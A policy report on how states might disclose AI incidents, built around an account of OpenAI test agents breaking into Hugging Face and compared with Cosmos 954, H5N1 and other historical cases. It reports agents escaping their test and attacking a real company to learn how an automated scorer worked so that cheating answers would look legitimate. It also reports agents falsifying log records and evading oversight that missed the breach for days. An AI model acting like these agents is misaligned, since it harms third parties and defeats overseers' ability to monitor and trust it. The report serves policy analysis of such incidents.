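OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and mentioned "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it described the second model as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. Hugging Face published a much longer technical timeline, which the security company Elastic dates to 27 July. OpenAI staff presented their findings at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August.

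The fullest accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarised its technical report and called the incident a "warning shot". METR, which evaluates AI systems, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with Redwood Research after three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

The investigators also corrected the first explanation of why the agents broke into Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI said that the agents had done it to get the test's solutions. METR found that they could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. A government that explained an agent's aims in its first notice could easily make a similar mistake, so state A would do better to say only whether a person had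 ordered the break-in.

In the escaped-agent scenario, A's company notices its agent after thirty-six hours. OpenAI took about nine days to notice its own after the first break-in at Hugging Face. A 48-hour reporting deadline that started with the break-in would have expired about a week before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. State B therefore needs a way to ask A whether one of A's agents is responsible, as well as a way to receive notices. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection by comparing what each had found, but a hospital in a rival state might be reluctant to do the same.

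### The Chinese model in the investigation

A Chinese open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) did help Hugging Face respond to the incident. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with leading commercial models, but their safety guardrails blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. The disclosure does not call this model Chinese, but it lists the developer as "zai-org", and Z.AI is one of the Chinese companies that American agencies accused of distillation in September.

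Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model developed by Z.AI, to reconstruct the attack. It says that AI also helped detect the intrusion, but does not name the model. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so the attack data and stolen credentials stayed inside the company and Z.AI did not gain access to them.

Hospitals in B could face the same refusals if they relied on A's commercial models during an attack. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. A would probably hesitate to offer such access to a rival, so B's responders would do better to follow Hugging Face's advice and have a capable model ready on their own computers.

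### What a rival's analyst could infer

The table below lists what an analyst might conclude from the August reports. The last column shows how sure she could be of each conclusion, which is often less certain than the fact it is based on.

| What the reports disclosed | What it suggests | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. | Capability: the agents can divide up a long attack without human direction, and OpenAI can run them in very large numbers. | High that they cooperated, low on how much it helped |
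| They needed under thirteen hours to get from one machine to administrative access in several groups of servers. | Capability: how fast the agents can work against a real company's defences. | High |
| About 95% of the agents used an unreleased model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and teamwork, among other things. | Capability: OpenAI may be getting more out of models of the same size by changing how it trains them. | High that the model exists, moderate on the reason for its performance |
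| No OpenAI model had ever answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks correctly. | Capability: OpenAI's models had answered the other 700 at least once. | Low as a measure of skill |
| OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. | Capability: the results show what the models can do with few restrictions. Security posture: research systems had weaker safeguards than products. | High |
| OpenAI took about nine days to discover the break-in. | Security posture: its monitoring of research systems was inadequate. | High for July, low for later months |
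| Staff saw warning signs in May and June but let the work continue. | Security posture: the people who saw the signs did not grasp their importance, or did not get the message to those who could act. | High for July, low for later months |
| Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records METR read. | Security posture: the company's logs may be unreliable evidence. | Moderate |
| OpenAI was isolating tests more strictly and expanding its monitoring of agents' reasoning, with a goal of alerting staff within thirty minutes. | Security posture: what OpenAI now watches, and which protections it had not finished. | Moderate, because plans can change |

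An analyst could easily mistake a precise score, such as 700 out of 898 (78%), for a useful test result. That score leaves 198 tasks unsolved, but METR says the benchmark's creators think 30–40% of the tasks, or at least 269, cannot be solved in the intended way. Either that estimate is too high or some of the 700 correct answers came from cheating, and the analyst can't tell which from the published figures.

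The number of agents is also a weak guide to what they can achieve. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent could not have reached, but it could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much distracted them. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the days METR studied. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, most of them extremely long, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which they caught making errors. A foreign analyst with only the published report would have to be even more cautious than the investigators, who were unsure despite having that much access.

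The two August reports seem to conflict about the falsified records. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR says that agents altered outputs in the records it received, although every case it found was a small and obvious test. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use different logs from the records METR received, but a rival would notice the discrepancy. A's security officials might not want B to know that A's records of an agent can be wrong, especially if A plans to offer those records as proof of an accident.

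Some details about security stay useful to a thief longer than others. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concentrates on the missed warnings. These are the most embarrassing disclosures, but they describe a monitoring system that OpenAI had already begun to replace. OpenAI says its newer monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The list of remedies is less embarrassing but probably more useful to an intelligence service, because it describes OpenAI's current security. For example, OpenAI wrote that it was still developing tools to stop tests across the whole company, which suggests that it did not yet have them in late August. A could avoid this kind of exposure by describing the protections it has finished and leaving out the timetable for the rest.

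### How much of this was new

The reports exposed only what they added to public knowledge, and much about GPT-5.6 Sol was already public. Anybody could already use a version of the model, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had published an evaluation of it. According to OpenAI's summary, the institute's results show such models getting better at sustaining long, complex cyber operations. The incident added evidence that they could do this on a real company's network. However, GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack.

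The fact that AI agents sometimes escape their tests was not new either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already counted 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, including escapes from tests and invented results.

The victim can learn much of the rest from its own evidence. Hugging Face used its logs to time the attack and trace the agents' route before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. In the scenario, B's hospitals would have similar logs, so by staying silent, A would mainly hide what the agent did elsewhere.

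The attack also used fewer novel methods than its scale might suggest. Elastic calls the route "familiar" and says its existing detection rules cover this type of behaviour. However, Elastic sells those rules, so it has a commercial reason to say this, and OpenAI reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points out that one software product's release notes credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws. An analyst could count these as a sign of the agents' skill, but OpenAI's models found some of them in a review after the incident. Even a patch can reveal a little about capability if its release notes name whoever found the flaw. A could ask the software's maker to leave the name out.

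Most of what was newly revealed about capabilities therefore concerns the unreleased model. Before July the public had no evaluation of it and apparently no reason to know it existed. By the end of August an analyst knew its approximate size, two of the abilities OpenAI had trained it for, and how it behaved over several days with few restrictions. The sample notice for the scenario withheld these kinds of detail under "the system". Nothing in OpenAI's reports suggests that Hugging Face needed these details to secure its servers.

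This information may not stay valuable for long. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If OpenAI is right, a rival gained a few months' notice of something it would have seen anyway.

### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI was most protective of how it builds and runs its models. It let METR describe the general terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR marks many of the cuts as "for IP", meaning OpenAI considered the material commercially valuable. These cuts include details of how OpenAI trained the unreleased model and some figures on the agents' budgets. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public one.

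A company could also use the label "IP" to hide embarrassing information. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. But those conclusions covered only seven agreed questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. These are questions about security posture, so the narrow scope kept independent investigators away from them without the need for redactions.

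Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, lists other omissions. OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt the company had given the agents and, unlike Hugging Face's report, contained no code. OpenAI did not answer her question about the prompt. METR did describe the instructions in general terms. Each agent was told to use one specified flaw and that it would fail if it used any other approach. This description is probably more useful than the code to a government trying to establish intent, and it reveals much less.

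OpenAI was more open about the methods of the attack. Its report gives much more detail than A should put in a first notice, but it came out more than five weeks after OpenAI had identified its agents. By then OpenAI had reported the flaws in its supplier's software and helped the supplier check the patches, and Hugging Face had closed the weaknesses in its own systems. This order fits the case for sharing information in tiers, with the methods explained after the flaws are fixed.

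The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. METR says this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong edition of the report, blamed OpenAI for setting such restrictive terms and wanted a neutral body with editorial independence and the kind of access that the NTSB, the American transport accident investigator, has. Such a body would learn far more than METR did, so a company that feared leaks to China would have more reason to resist it.

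### Detailed reports that do not warn a foreign government

A report can reveal a lot about its author and still be useless as a warning to a particular country. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI said that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and "a few accounts" during other tests. It promised to notify the services' owners directly. The update did not include the account holders' countries, so a foreign government could not tell from it whether it had reason to ask for more information.

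The breach of the Australian health data portal that VOA mentioned, which the Australian government attributed to an OpenAI agent, is closer to the scenario in this respect. OpenAI's August technical report doesn't mention the portal, presumably because it covers only the Hugging Face incident. An Australian official who read all 37 pages would learn about OpenAI's monitoring, its unreleased model and its plans for future tests, but not that an agent had been in an Australian system. A one-sentence notice to the right Australian office would have been more useful to Australia and revealed much less about OpenAI.

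### Secret and military systems

The Hugging Face reports are encouraging for anyone who wants companies to disclose more, but they don't show that disclosure was harmless. If a foreign intelligence service used the reports to steal or improve a model, the public might not find out for years. OpenAI also chose what to publish, and it had customers to reassure. Hugging Face cooperated with OpenAI throughout, which a rival state might not do.

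A government reporting on a military or secret system would have more to lose. OpenAI could explain the purpose of its test because ExploitGym is a public benchmark and companies openly measure their models' hacking skills. A military agent's purpose may be secret. Suppose A's armed forces had built an agent to enter the networks of a third country, C, and it spread into B's hospitals by mistake. A could truthfully tell B that nobody had ordered the agent to enter B. But the best proof would be the agent's instructions, which would name C as the target.

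## How much did states tell after their hardware failed on foreign soil?

In January 1978 a secret Soviet satellite that tracked American warships broke up over Canada, and radioactive parts of its nuclear reactor fell on the north of the country. The Soviet Union had to decide how much to tell foreign responders about a machine it had never described in public. A state would face much the same decision if its military AI agent spread into hospitals in a country it was not meant to reach.

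### What Moscow told Washington about Cosmos 954

The US military noticed in November 1977 that the satellite Cosmos 954 was losing height. In mid-December, according to Time's *Cosmos 954*, the satellite failed to respond to a command that should have sent its reactor into a much higher orbit. On 6 January it began to tumble.

*Operation Morning Light* (Dean and Lackenbauer, 2018) describes the private exchange that followed. On 12 January Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, summoned the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and asked for information that would help protect the public. The Soviets replied within two days that the power plant was "explosive-proof" and designed to burn up in the atmosphere. But they said that because the satellite had lost pressure, some parts might reach the ground and cause "insignificant local contamination". They said this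 would need only the usual cleaning up, though one American official wondered what that meant for a reactor that had fallen from space.

Time reports that Brzezinski found this answer "somewhat reassuring" but "not fully satisfactory". He kept asking, and Dobrynin assured him that the uranium could not explode. On 23 January Moscow confirmed that the satellite would come down the next day.

These replies addressed Washington's worst fear and revealed almost nothing about the reactor. They were reasonable messages for a national security adviser, but of little use to anyone who might have to collect the debris.

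Washington was also slow to share what it knew. It had set up a working group on the satellite on 19 December but did not tell its allies until 18 January, partly because officials thought telling each extra country would make a leak more likely. Canada learned of the danger on 19 January. The American search teams had about seven weeks to prepare, while many of the Canadian agencies involved had less than a day.

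### What Canada had to find out for itself

Moscow gave Canada no warning. Canada's account is in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), a copy of the legal documents on the Japanese space agency's website. On the day of the crash, a Canadian official gave the Soviet ambassador in Ottawa a list of urgent questions. The ambassador replied that parts might have fallen near the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, and that there should be no sizeable hazard. He also offered to send specialists to help clean up and remove the remains. The Canadians said they urgently needed answers to their questions.

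The Canadians repeated their questions on 27 January and several times after that. The embassy first described the reactor in writing on 21 March, eight weeks after the crash. In that note it mentioned fuel elements with a beryllium reflector and repeated that the design provided for the reactor's total destruction. The Canadians considered a second note, on 31 May, more helpful, but the main phase of their search had ended on 20 April.

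Searchers had meanwhile found the beryllium themselves. Aircraft with gamma-ray detectors searched a strip 600 kilometres long, and helicopters took teams to whatever the aircraft detected. On 4 February one team walked up to a cluster of beryllium rods and cylinders and measured more than 100 roentgens an hour. A health physicist on the team later said that two hours of holding an object that gave off about 200 roentgens an hour would probably kill a person. The searchers had detectors and protective clothing, but two travellers on a dog-sled trip had already examined another piece of the satellite without either. They were lucky to receive only about as much radiation as one or two X-rays would give.

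Moscow could have greatly helped the teams on the ice with one sentence in January warning that beryllium parts from around the reactor might survive and could be dangerously radioactive.

The assurances about the design were less useful. Krey, Leifer and colleagues (1979), in *Atmospheric burnup of the cosmos-954 reactor*, sampled the upper atmosphere with balloons and found uranium particles consistent with the reactor having only partly burned up. The Government of Canada's *Previous nuclear incidents and accidents* says the crash scattered radioactivity over 124,000 square kilometres and searchers recovered about 0.1% of the power source. The Soviet notes may have truthfully described what the engineers intended, but responders needed to know what had survived. A notice about an escaped AI agent could easily repeat this mistake by describing the safeguards that should have contained the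 agent.

### Did the silence protect the reactor's design?

The day after the crash, the CIA's *RORSAT Enters in Canada* (1978) identified the reactor as probably a Romashka, a known Soviet type. This was apparently wrong, because laboratory work on the debris later showed that the fuel was an alloy of uranium and molybdenum, whereas the Romashka used uranium carbide. Dean and Lackenbauer confirm that the United States learned about Soviet reactor design from the recovered fuel.

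So the silence protected the design for a few months at most. In January, nobody could be sure that searchers would find anything in the Canadian Arctic, and if the reactor had burned up completely, saying nothing would have kept the secret. But Moscow stayed silent for weeks after Canada had begun collecting the pieces, when there was much less left to protect.

The secrecy also encouraged rumours. The CIA's *COSMOS 954, Crash of a RORSAT* (1978), a review of foreign reactions, cites Chilean and Yugoslav reports that an American weapon might have destroyed the satellite. The CIA had no explicit evidence that the Soviet government believed this, though it thought someone in the defence ministry had probably suggested it. In Canada, Parliament heard heated questions about whether both superpowers were holding back information, according to Radio Canada International (2017).

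Canada spent almost C$14 million on the search and clean-up, and claimed C$6,041,174.70 of it from the Soviet Union. Under the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, a launching state must pay for damage on the ground even if it was not at fault. Canada still complained in its claim that Moscow had failed to limit the harm, because it gave no warning and answered Canada's questions late and incompletely. In April 1981 the two governments settled for C$3 million. The settlement does not mention the unanswered questions, so it is impossible to tell whether any of the money was for Moscow's failure to provide information.

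### American bombs in Spain and Greenland

In the 1960s, the United States had two serious accidents with nuclear weapons on allied or friendly territory. In both cases, it gave a great deal of practical help but was much less open about the weapons.

On 17 January 1966 an American bomber collided with a tanker aircraft above the Spanish village of Palomares, and four hydrogen bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the fields, but there was no nuclear explosion. The US Air Force admitted within days that the bomber had carried nuclear weapons and said there was no danger to public health. It took about six weeks to admit publicly that one bomb was missing. Franco's government knew far more than the villagers and also preferred to say little.

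The missing bomb had fallen into the sea, and the US Navy found it with help from a local fisherman, Francisco Simó Orts, who had watched it come down. A country that has lost something dangerous may therefore need information from the country where it landed. In the escaped-agent scenario, state A's company doesn't know where all the copies of its agent went, and state B's hospitals may have the only records that show where they are. If A says nothing, B has no reason to volunteer those records.

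On 21 January 1968, a bomber carrying four more hydrogen bombs crashed on the sea ice at Thule in Greenland. The explosion again spread plutonium, and Danish scientists worked with the Americans on the clean-up. Denmark, which governed Greenland, officially allowed no nuclear weapons on its territory, but in 1957 its prime minister had secretly let the US government know that he would not object to them in Greenland. Danes did not learn this until 1995, so some of the secrecy protected the Danish government from its own voters.

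American documents released later show that officials also planned to call an underwater search that summer a survey of the seabed and not tell the Danes that it was for part of a weapon. The documents led to reports that a whole bomb was still missing, but a Danish study concluded in 2009 that the search had been for a component. A brief explanation in 1968 might have prevented the confusion, though it would have revealed something about how the bomb was built.

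American personnel were in both countries, so they could collect dangerous wreckage themselves without explaining how it worked. Rivals can't rely on such access. When the Soviet Union offered to send specialists, Canada asked for answers instead, and B probably wouldn't let A's engineers into its hospital servers. A would therefore have to write down much of what it could show an ally in person.

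### India's missile and Pakistan's questions

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile that crashed near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It had no warhead and killed nobody. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so Pakistan most needed to know whether this was the start of an attack.

Pakistan's military disclosed the incident first, on the evening of 10 March. India's defence ministry confirmed the launch on 11 March. The ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, called the incident deeply regrettable and announced an inquiry. Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately, although the two militaries have a hotline.

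Pakistan's foreign ministry rejected the explanation as too simple and asked for a joint investigation. It wanted to know:

- what kind of missile it was and what path it had taken
- whether it could destroy itself in flight, and why it had not
- whether India keeps missiles ready to fire during routine maintenance
- whether India's armed forces had really been in control of it
- why India had waited to say anything.

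India could have answered some of these questions at little risk. Pakistan had tracked the missile and had the wreckage, so refusing to name the type protected very little. Saying who had been in control would also have revealed little about the missile and might have been reassuring. But an honest answer about how India keeps its missiles would have been useful to Pakistani war planners, and a joint investigation would have given Pakistani officers a chance to ask for more. In August India dismissed three air force officers who it said had departed from standard procedures, but Pakistan still wanted a joint investigation.

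The missile was in the air for less than seven minutes. No notice could have protected the people below, and even a very fast one might have reached Pakistan's commanders after the crash. Notice would have helped by discouraging retaliation over the following hours, but India gave none in that time. The crisis stayed small because Pakistan showed restraint and because, by luck, the missile landed where it did.

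India and Pakistan already had two agreements on similar incidents, but neither covered this one. A 2005 agreement requires advance notice of ballistic missile tests, but this launch apparently involved a cruise missile and was not a test. A 2007 agreement requires each side to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, but this missile was unarmed. American and Chinese officials who are still deciding what counts as an AI incident should expect the first serious one to fall outside their categories too.

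### The monitoring stations after Nyonoksa

Russia's accident at Nyonoksa happened on its own territory, but neighbouring countries had reason to worry about radiation. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at this naval test range on the White Sea killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. The defence ministry at first said a rocket engine had exploded and no radiation had been released. The nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise in radiation, then removed the report from its website. Rosatom later said its staff had been working on an "isotope power source". American officials believed the accident involved a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

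Two days after the explosion, the two nearest Russian stations in the international network that monitors sound and air for signs of nuclear tests stopped sending data. Two more stopped on 13 August. Russia told the network's operator that there were communication problems, and some of the stations later resumed sending data. The timing was suspicious, but outsiders have not proved that officials switched the stations off.

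Officials would have had a motive to withhold readings from stations that detect radioactive particles. The readings can reassure neighbours that levels are low, but the mixture of particles may also show a specialist what kind of device exploded. Coe and Vaynman would call the safety information and the secret colocated.

Hospital staff in Arkhangelsk said nobody had warned them that the injured men they treated were contaminated. The doctors and patients were Russian, so rivalry between states can't explain the lack of warning. A military that hides an accident from its own country's hospitals is unlikely to warn a rival's hospitals any sooner.

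### What the 1992 UN principles ask for

The Cosmos 954 crash eventually led to a rule about what to report. Terekhov's *Review and Revision of the Principles* (1993) traces the UN General Assembly's *Principles Relevant to the Use of Nuclear Power Sources in Outer Space* (1992) to the crash almost fifteen years earlier. Two American officials, Sholtis and Rashkow, wrote during the negotiations that delegates had agreed on notification of re-entry but were still divided over the full set of principles.

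Under Principle 5, a state must inform the countries concerned and the UN if its nuclear-powered satellite malfunctions and radioactive material may return to Earth. The table compares the information this notice must contain with what Moscow told Canada.

| What Principle 5 requires | What Moscow had provided by the end of 24 January 1978 | What the sender can still keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| The launching state, and an address for questions | An embassy that took eight weeks to describe the reactor in writing | Who built and operated the satellite |
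| Its official designation, and the date and place of launch | Moscow had already informed the UN of the launch | Very little |
| Whatever is needed to predict when and where it will fall | Nothing before the crash. Afterwards, a suggestion that parts might be near the Aleutians | Why it failed |
| Its general function | A public statement about the "exploration and use of outer space" | What its radar could detect |
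| Whether it carries a reactor or a radioisotope source | Confirmation of a reactor, which Canada already knew about | How the reactor works |
| The probable form, amount and radioactivity of the fuel and parts likely to reach the ground | An assurance that there should be no sizeable hazard | The design of anything that burns up |

The last row is the cleverest because it limits the question about the reactor to what someone on the ground might need to know to handle it, which would have included the beryllium. The sample AI notice earlier in this report follows a similar rule. It lists the machines the agent has reached but doesn't describe how the agent works.

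The timing requirements would also have helped. A state has to report a malfunction as soon as it knows of it, and send updates more often as re-entry approaches. If Moscow had reported the malfunction when the satellite began to tumble, Canada would have had eighteen days to prepare instead of five.

However, a government could probably comply with the principles while saying very little. If it trusts its engineers, it can report that no parts are likely to reach the ground, and the bland Soviet description of the satellite's purpose might pass as its "general function". States must answer further questions promptly, but only "as far as reasonably practicable". The principles are also a General Assembly resolution, so they do not bind states as a treaty would.

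Under Principle 7, countries with tracking stations are to share what they know, which might have shortened Washington's delay in 1978. But this duty begins "upon the notification of an expected re-entry". If the launching state gives no notice, the others could argue that the duty never began.

### What an AI agent does not leave behind

Canada managed without Moscow's answers because it could measure what it needed to know. Gamma-ray detectors pick up radioactive debris regardless of who built the reactor, and the debris stays where it lands. Once a team had sealed a piece in a lead-lined container, it was no longer a threat. The missing information did not create more debris, but it made the search slower, more expensive and more dangerous.

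An AI agent can keep spreading while A and B decide what to say. B's logs may show what the agent has done on B's machines, as Hugging Face's did, but a hospital has no instrument for predicting what an unfamiliar agent will do next. Canada could survive an eight-week wait for an answer, but an answer that late would be useless to B.

Canada also had a neighbour that was tracking the satellite and could estimate its path before it fell. No third country can observe agents moving between private computer networks that closely, so B may depend on A for its first warning.

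What an AI agent leaves behind could also reveal much more than the remains of the Soviet reactor did. American scientists had only a few fragments from which to work out the reactor's fuel. If A's agent runs on its company's own computers, it may leave B little beyond logs and some discarded programs. But if the agent has copied the model onto a server in B, B's engineers may be able to run and study it. A would still have good reason to tell B where the copy is, because the hospitals need to shut it down, but that would lead its rival to a working version of the system A most wanted to hide.

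## Can the dangerous detail be cut out? The 2011–2012 H5N1 papers

Tiered notices and protective measures both work only if state A can warn state B about a harm without explaining how to cause it. In 2011, American biosecurity advisers tried to do this with two scientific papers about bird flu. By the following spring they had reversed their advice, and journals published both papers with their methods.

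### What the two groups had shown

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people and very rarely passes from one person to another. About 60% of the people known to have caught it had died. The true rate may be lower, because the figure leaves out people who never saw a doctor (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). Until 2011 nobody knew whether the virus could spread efficiently between mammals.

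Two groups, both partly funded by the US government, altered H5N1 in the laboratory until ferrets could pass it to each other through the air. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Relatively few genetic changes were enough to make the virus spread this way. Flu researchers often use ferrets because their illness resembles human flu in some respects. The experiments could not show how likely those changes were to happen in nature, or whether the altered viruses would spread between people.

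Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. Both papers contained the general finding, the specific genetic changes and the methods. The general finding gave governments reason to take the threat of a pandemic more seriously. The list of changes could help a laboratory notice if viruses in local poultry were becoming more dangerous, but it could also help somebody trying to make such a virus.

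### From redaction to full publication

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers before publication. The board could advise but had no power over the journals. *Dual Use Research of Concern* (Patterson, 2012), a presentation by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) official who dealt with the board, dates the board's first findings to November 2011. The board recommended publishing the conclusions without the experimental details and mutation data that would let others repeat the work.

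NIH announced this advice on 20 December and said the government was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them. *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013) reprints NIH's statement and the other official documents. In January, the board's members explained that the possible harm was "of unusually high magnitude". They thought the basic result alone would give society most of the benefit, because governments could start preparing once they knew that the virus could adapt to mammals.

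The researchers and journals agreed to cooperate, but Holtcamp reports that *Science* made its cooperation conditional on a "written, transparent plan" for giving the missing details to all responsible scientists who asked for them for their work.

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible between mammals, but the pause lasted about a year, according to Epstein (2025) in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

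The World Health Organization (WHO) then brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security and agreed that redacting them was not viable, given the urgent public health need. They preferred to publish both in full, but only after the research had been explained to the public and the safety of further work had been reviewed. Some members had a stake in the outcome. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that the group included Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the US institute that had funded them.

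Both researchers revised their papers. Fouchier made clear that his altered virus had not been highly lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air. The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider the new versions, unpublished data on the virus in the field, and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further corrections.

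The majority thought that neither paper would soon enable anyone to make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, and that the data would help laboratories monitor the virus. The six dissenters read the same revised text and concluded that Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that the data would be of much use for existing monitoring in the near future.

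The US health secretary accepted the advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and Fouchier's followed in *Science* in June, after the Dutch government had insisted on an export licence.

The reversal is weaker evidence against redaction than it may seem, because the board was judging revised papers in March. If the earlier versions had been as clear about the ferrets, some members might never have asked for cuts. But Ken Berns, a board member, gave Holtcamp another explanation, saying that there was no good international mechanism for passing the details to people who needed them and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

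### Why the need-to-know list never existed

It was never clear who would decide which scientists qualified. Participants at the WHO meeting could not settle what the criteria should be or which organisation should apply them. An American agency would have been a delicate choice, because the viruses originally came from countries with outbreaks, through a WHO network for sharing samples. In May 2011, after years of difficult negotiations, WHO's members had adopted a new framework under which countries that share flu viruses should also share in the benefits. If an American agency had decided, a health ministry that had supplied samples might have had to ask Washington for permission to read what scientists had learned from them. The board's majority worried in March that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information, and would cooperate less.

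No one knew how to bind the recipients to secrecy either. A secrecy agreement with an American university is fairly simple to enforce, but one with a government laboratory on another continent is not. The WHO report listed security and liability among the matters that would need international agreement. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* points out that a 1985 American directive recognised no option between open publication and classification.

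The number of recipients was probably the hardest problem. Laboratories that monitor flu are spread across many countries, including those where H5N1 was circulating in birds. All of them might have had good reason to see the list of genetic changes, and *Science* wanted other responsible scientists to have access too. The WHO report concluded that getting the information to such scattered groups while keeping it confidential posed "insurmountable practical problems". A list of recipients short enough to be secure would have left out many of the laboratories most likely to encounter the virus first.

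A central laboratory could in theory have kept the list, compared it with genetic sequences that others sent in, and told the senders only whether there was cause for alarm. But countries would have had to send their data abroad and trust the answer. Somebody could also have submitted invented sequences to find out which ones raised the alarm.

Finally, specialists might have worked out the missing details anyway. The WHO participants noted that both groups had used well-known methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could easily reconstruct what the editors had removed. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports that Fouchier had also described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board reviewed his paper.

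### Unworkable in principle, or merely unprepared?

Someone who thinks redaction could never have worked will emphasise the last two problems. The useful part of a paper will leak if it has to reach laboratories all over the world, and experts may be able to reconstruct it even without a leak. On this view, a well-staffed office with good lawyers would only have delayed the release by a few months.

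Another reading is that redaction failed because people tried to set up the system only once they needed it. The WHO group said that nobody could set one up "in the very short term", and that other research might need one in future. The American board recommended publication but also urged the government to build a secure way of sharing sensitive findings, and the six dissenters agreed on this point. The Geneva meeting showed that a small international group can read such papers under guard, at least for two days.

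Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, wrote in a leaked letter that the organisers had designed the March meeting to produce the board's second decision. He complained that the board had heard from nobody who did frontline monitoring of H5N1, and that the experts who did speak had a stake in this kind of research. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes the letter at length, but it appeared in CIDRAP News, which is published by the centre Osterholm directed. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, Patterson replied that the agenda was designed only to produce a rigorous discussion. She added that NIH had sent Osterholm and the other members a draft beforehand and could find no comments from him.

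Osterholm's point about monitoring helps decide between the two readings, whoever is right about the agenda. Experts at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him that the data would not fundamentally change how affected countries monitored and controlled the virus unless those countries got major new resources. If so, few laboratories needed the details in 2012, and sharing them with a short list of recipients might have been enough for a while. The need-to-know scheme looks impossible mainly if the majority was right that laboratories in many countries could use the data soon.

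Lack of preparation seems to be the better explanation of what happened in those few months. Nobody built a scheme to keep the details secret, so nobody tested whether one could work. But even a finished scheme would soon have run into a harder problem, because the list of genetic changes was useful to monitoring laboratories for much the same reason that it was dangerous. Removing the methods would have harmed those laboratories little, but it would also have protected little, since the methods were already well known.

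The United States has since put more effort into controlling which experiments it pays for. Under rules that the health department issued in 2013, it would fund research of this kind on H5N1 only if it expected the scientists to share their findings broadly. This avoids ending up with a finished paper that nobody dares to publish. A government cannot screen an AI accident in the same way, because it does not know beforehand what the accident will reveal. Proposals for selective release continue. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* still recommends secure platforms that give genuine researchers access and record what they read.

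### Is the warning a separate fact from the recipe?

Anyone writing an incident report can apply the lesson of H5N1 by asking what the recipient has to do, and whether it can do this without the information that would let someone repeat the harm. The writer can cut that information if the recipient doesn't need it. Otherwise the warning has to include it, and the only choices left are who should receive the warning and when.

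The table applies this test to the bird flu papers, an older food safety study and some possible AI incidents. Holtcamp describes the food safety study, a 2005 paper about the danger of someone poisoning the milk supply. The US health department asked the journal not to publish it, but the journal did.

| What the report says | What the recipient has to do | Are the warning and the recipe separate? |
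|---|---|---|
| H5N1 can adapt to spread between mammals. | Prepare for a pandemic | Yes, although the news may encourage others to try |
| These genetic changes helped it to spread. | Look for them in viruses from birds | No |
| The milk supply is vulnerable at this point. | Protect that point | No |
| An escaped agent has entered these hospital servers. | Disconnect them | Yes |
| This request gets past the safeguards of several companies' models. | Block it and similar requests | Only for some readers. The public can do without the request, but the companies need it or something close to it. |
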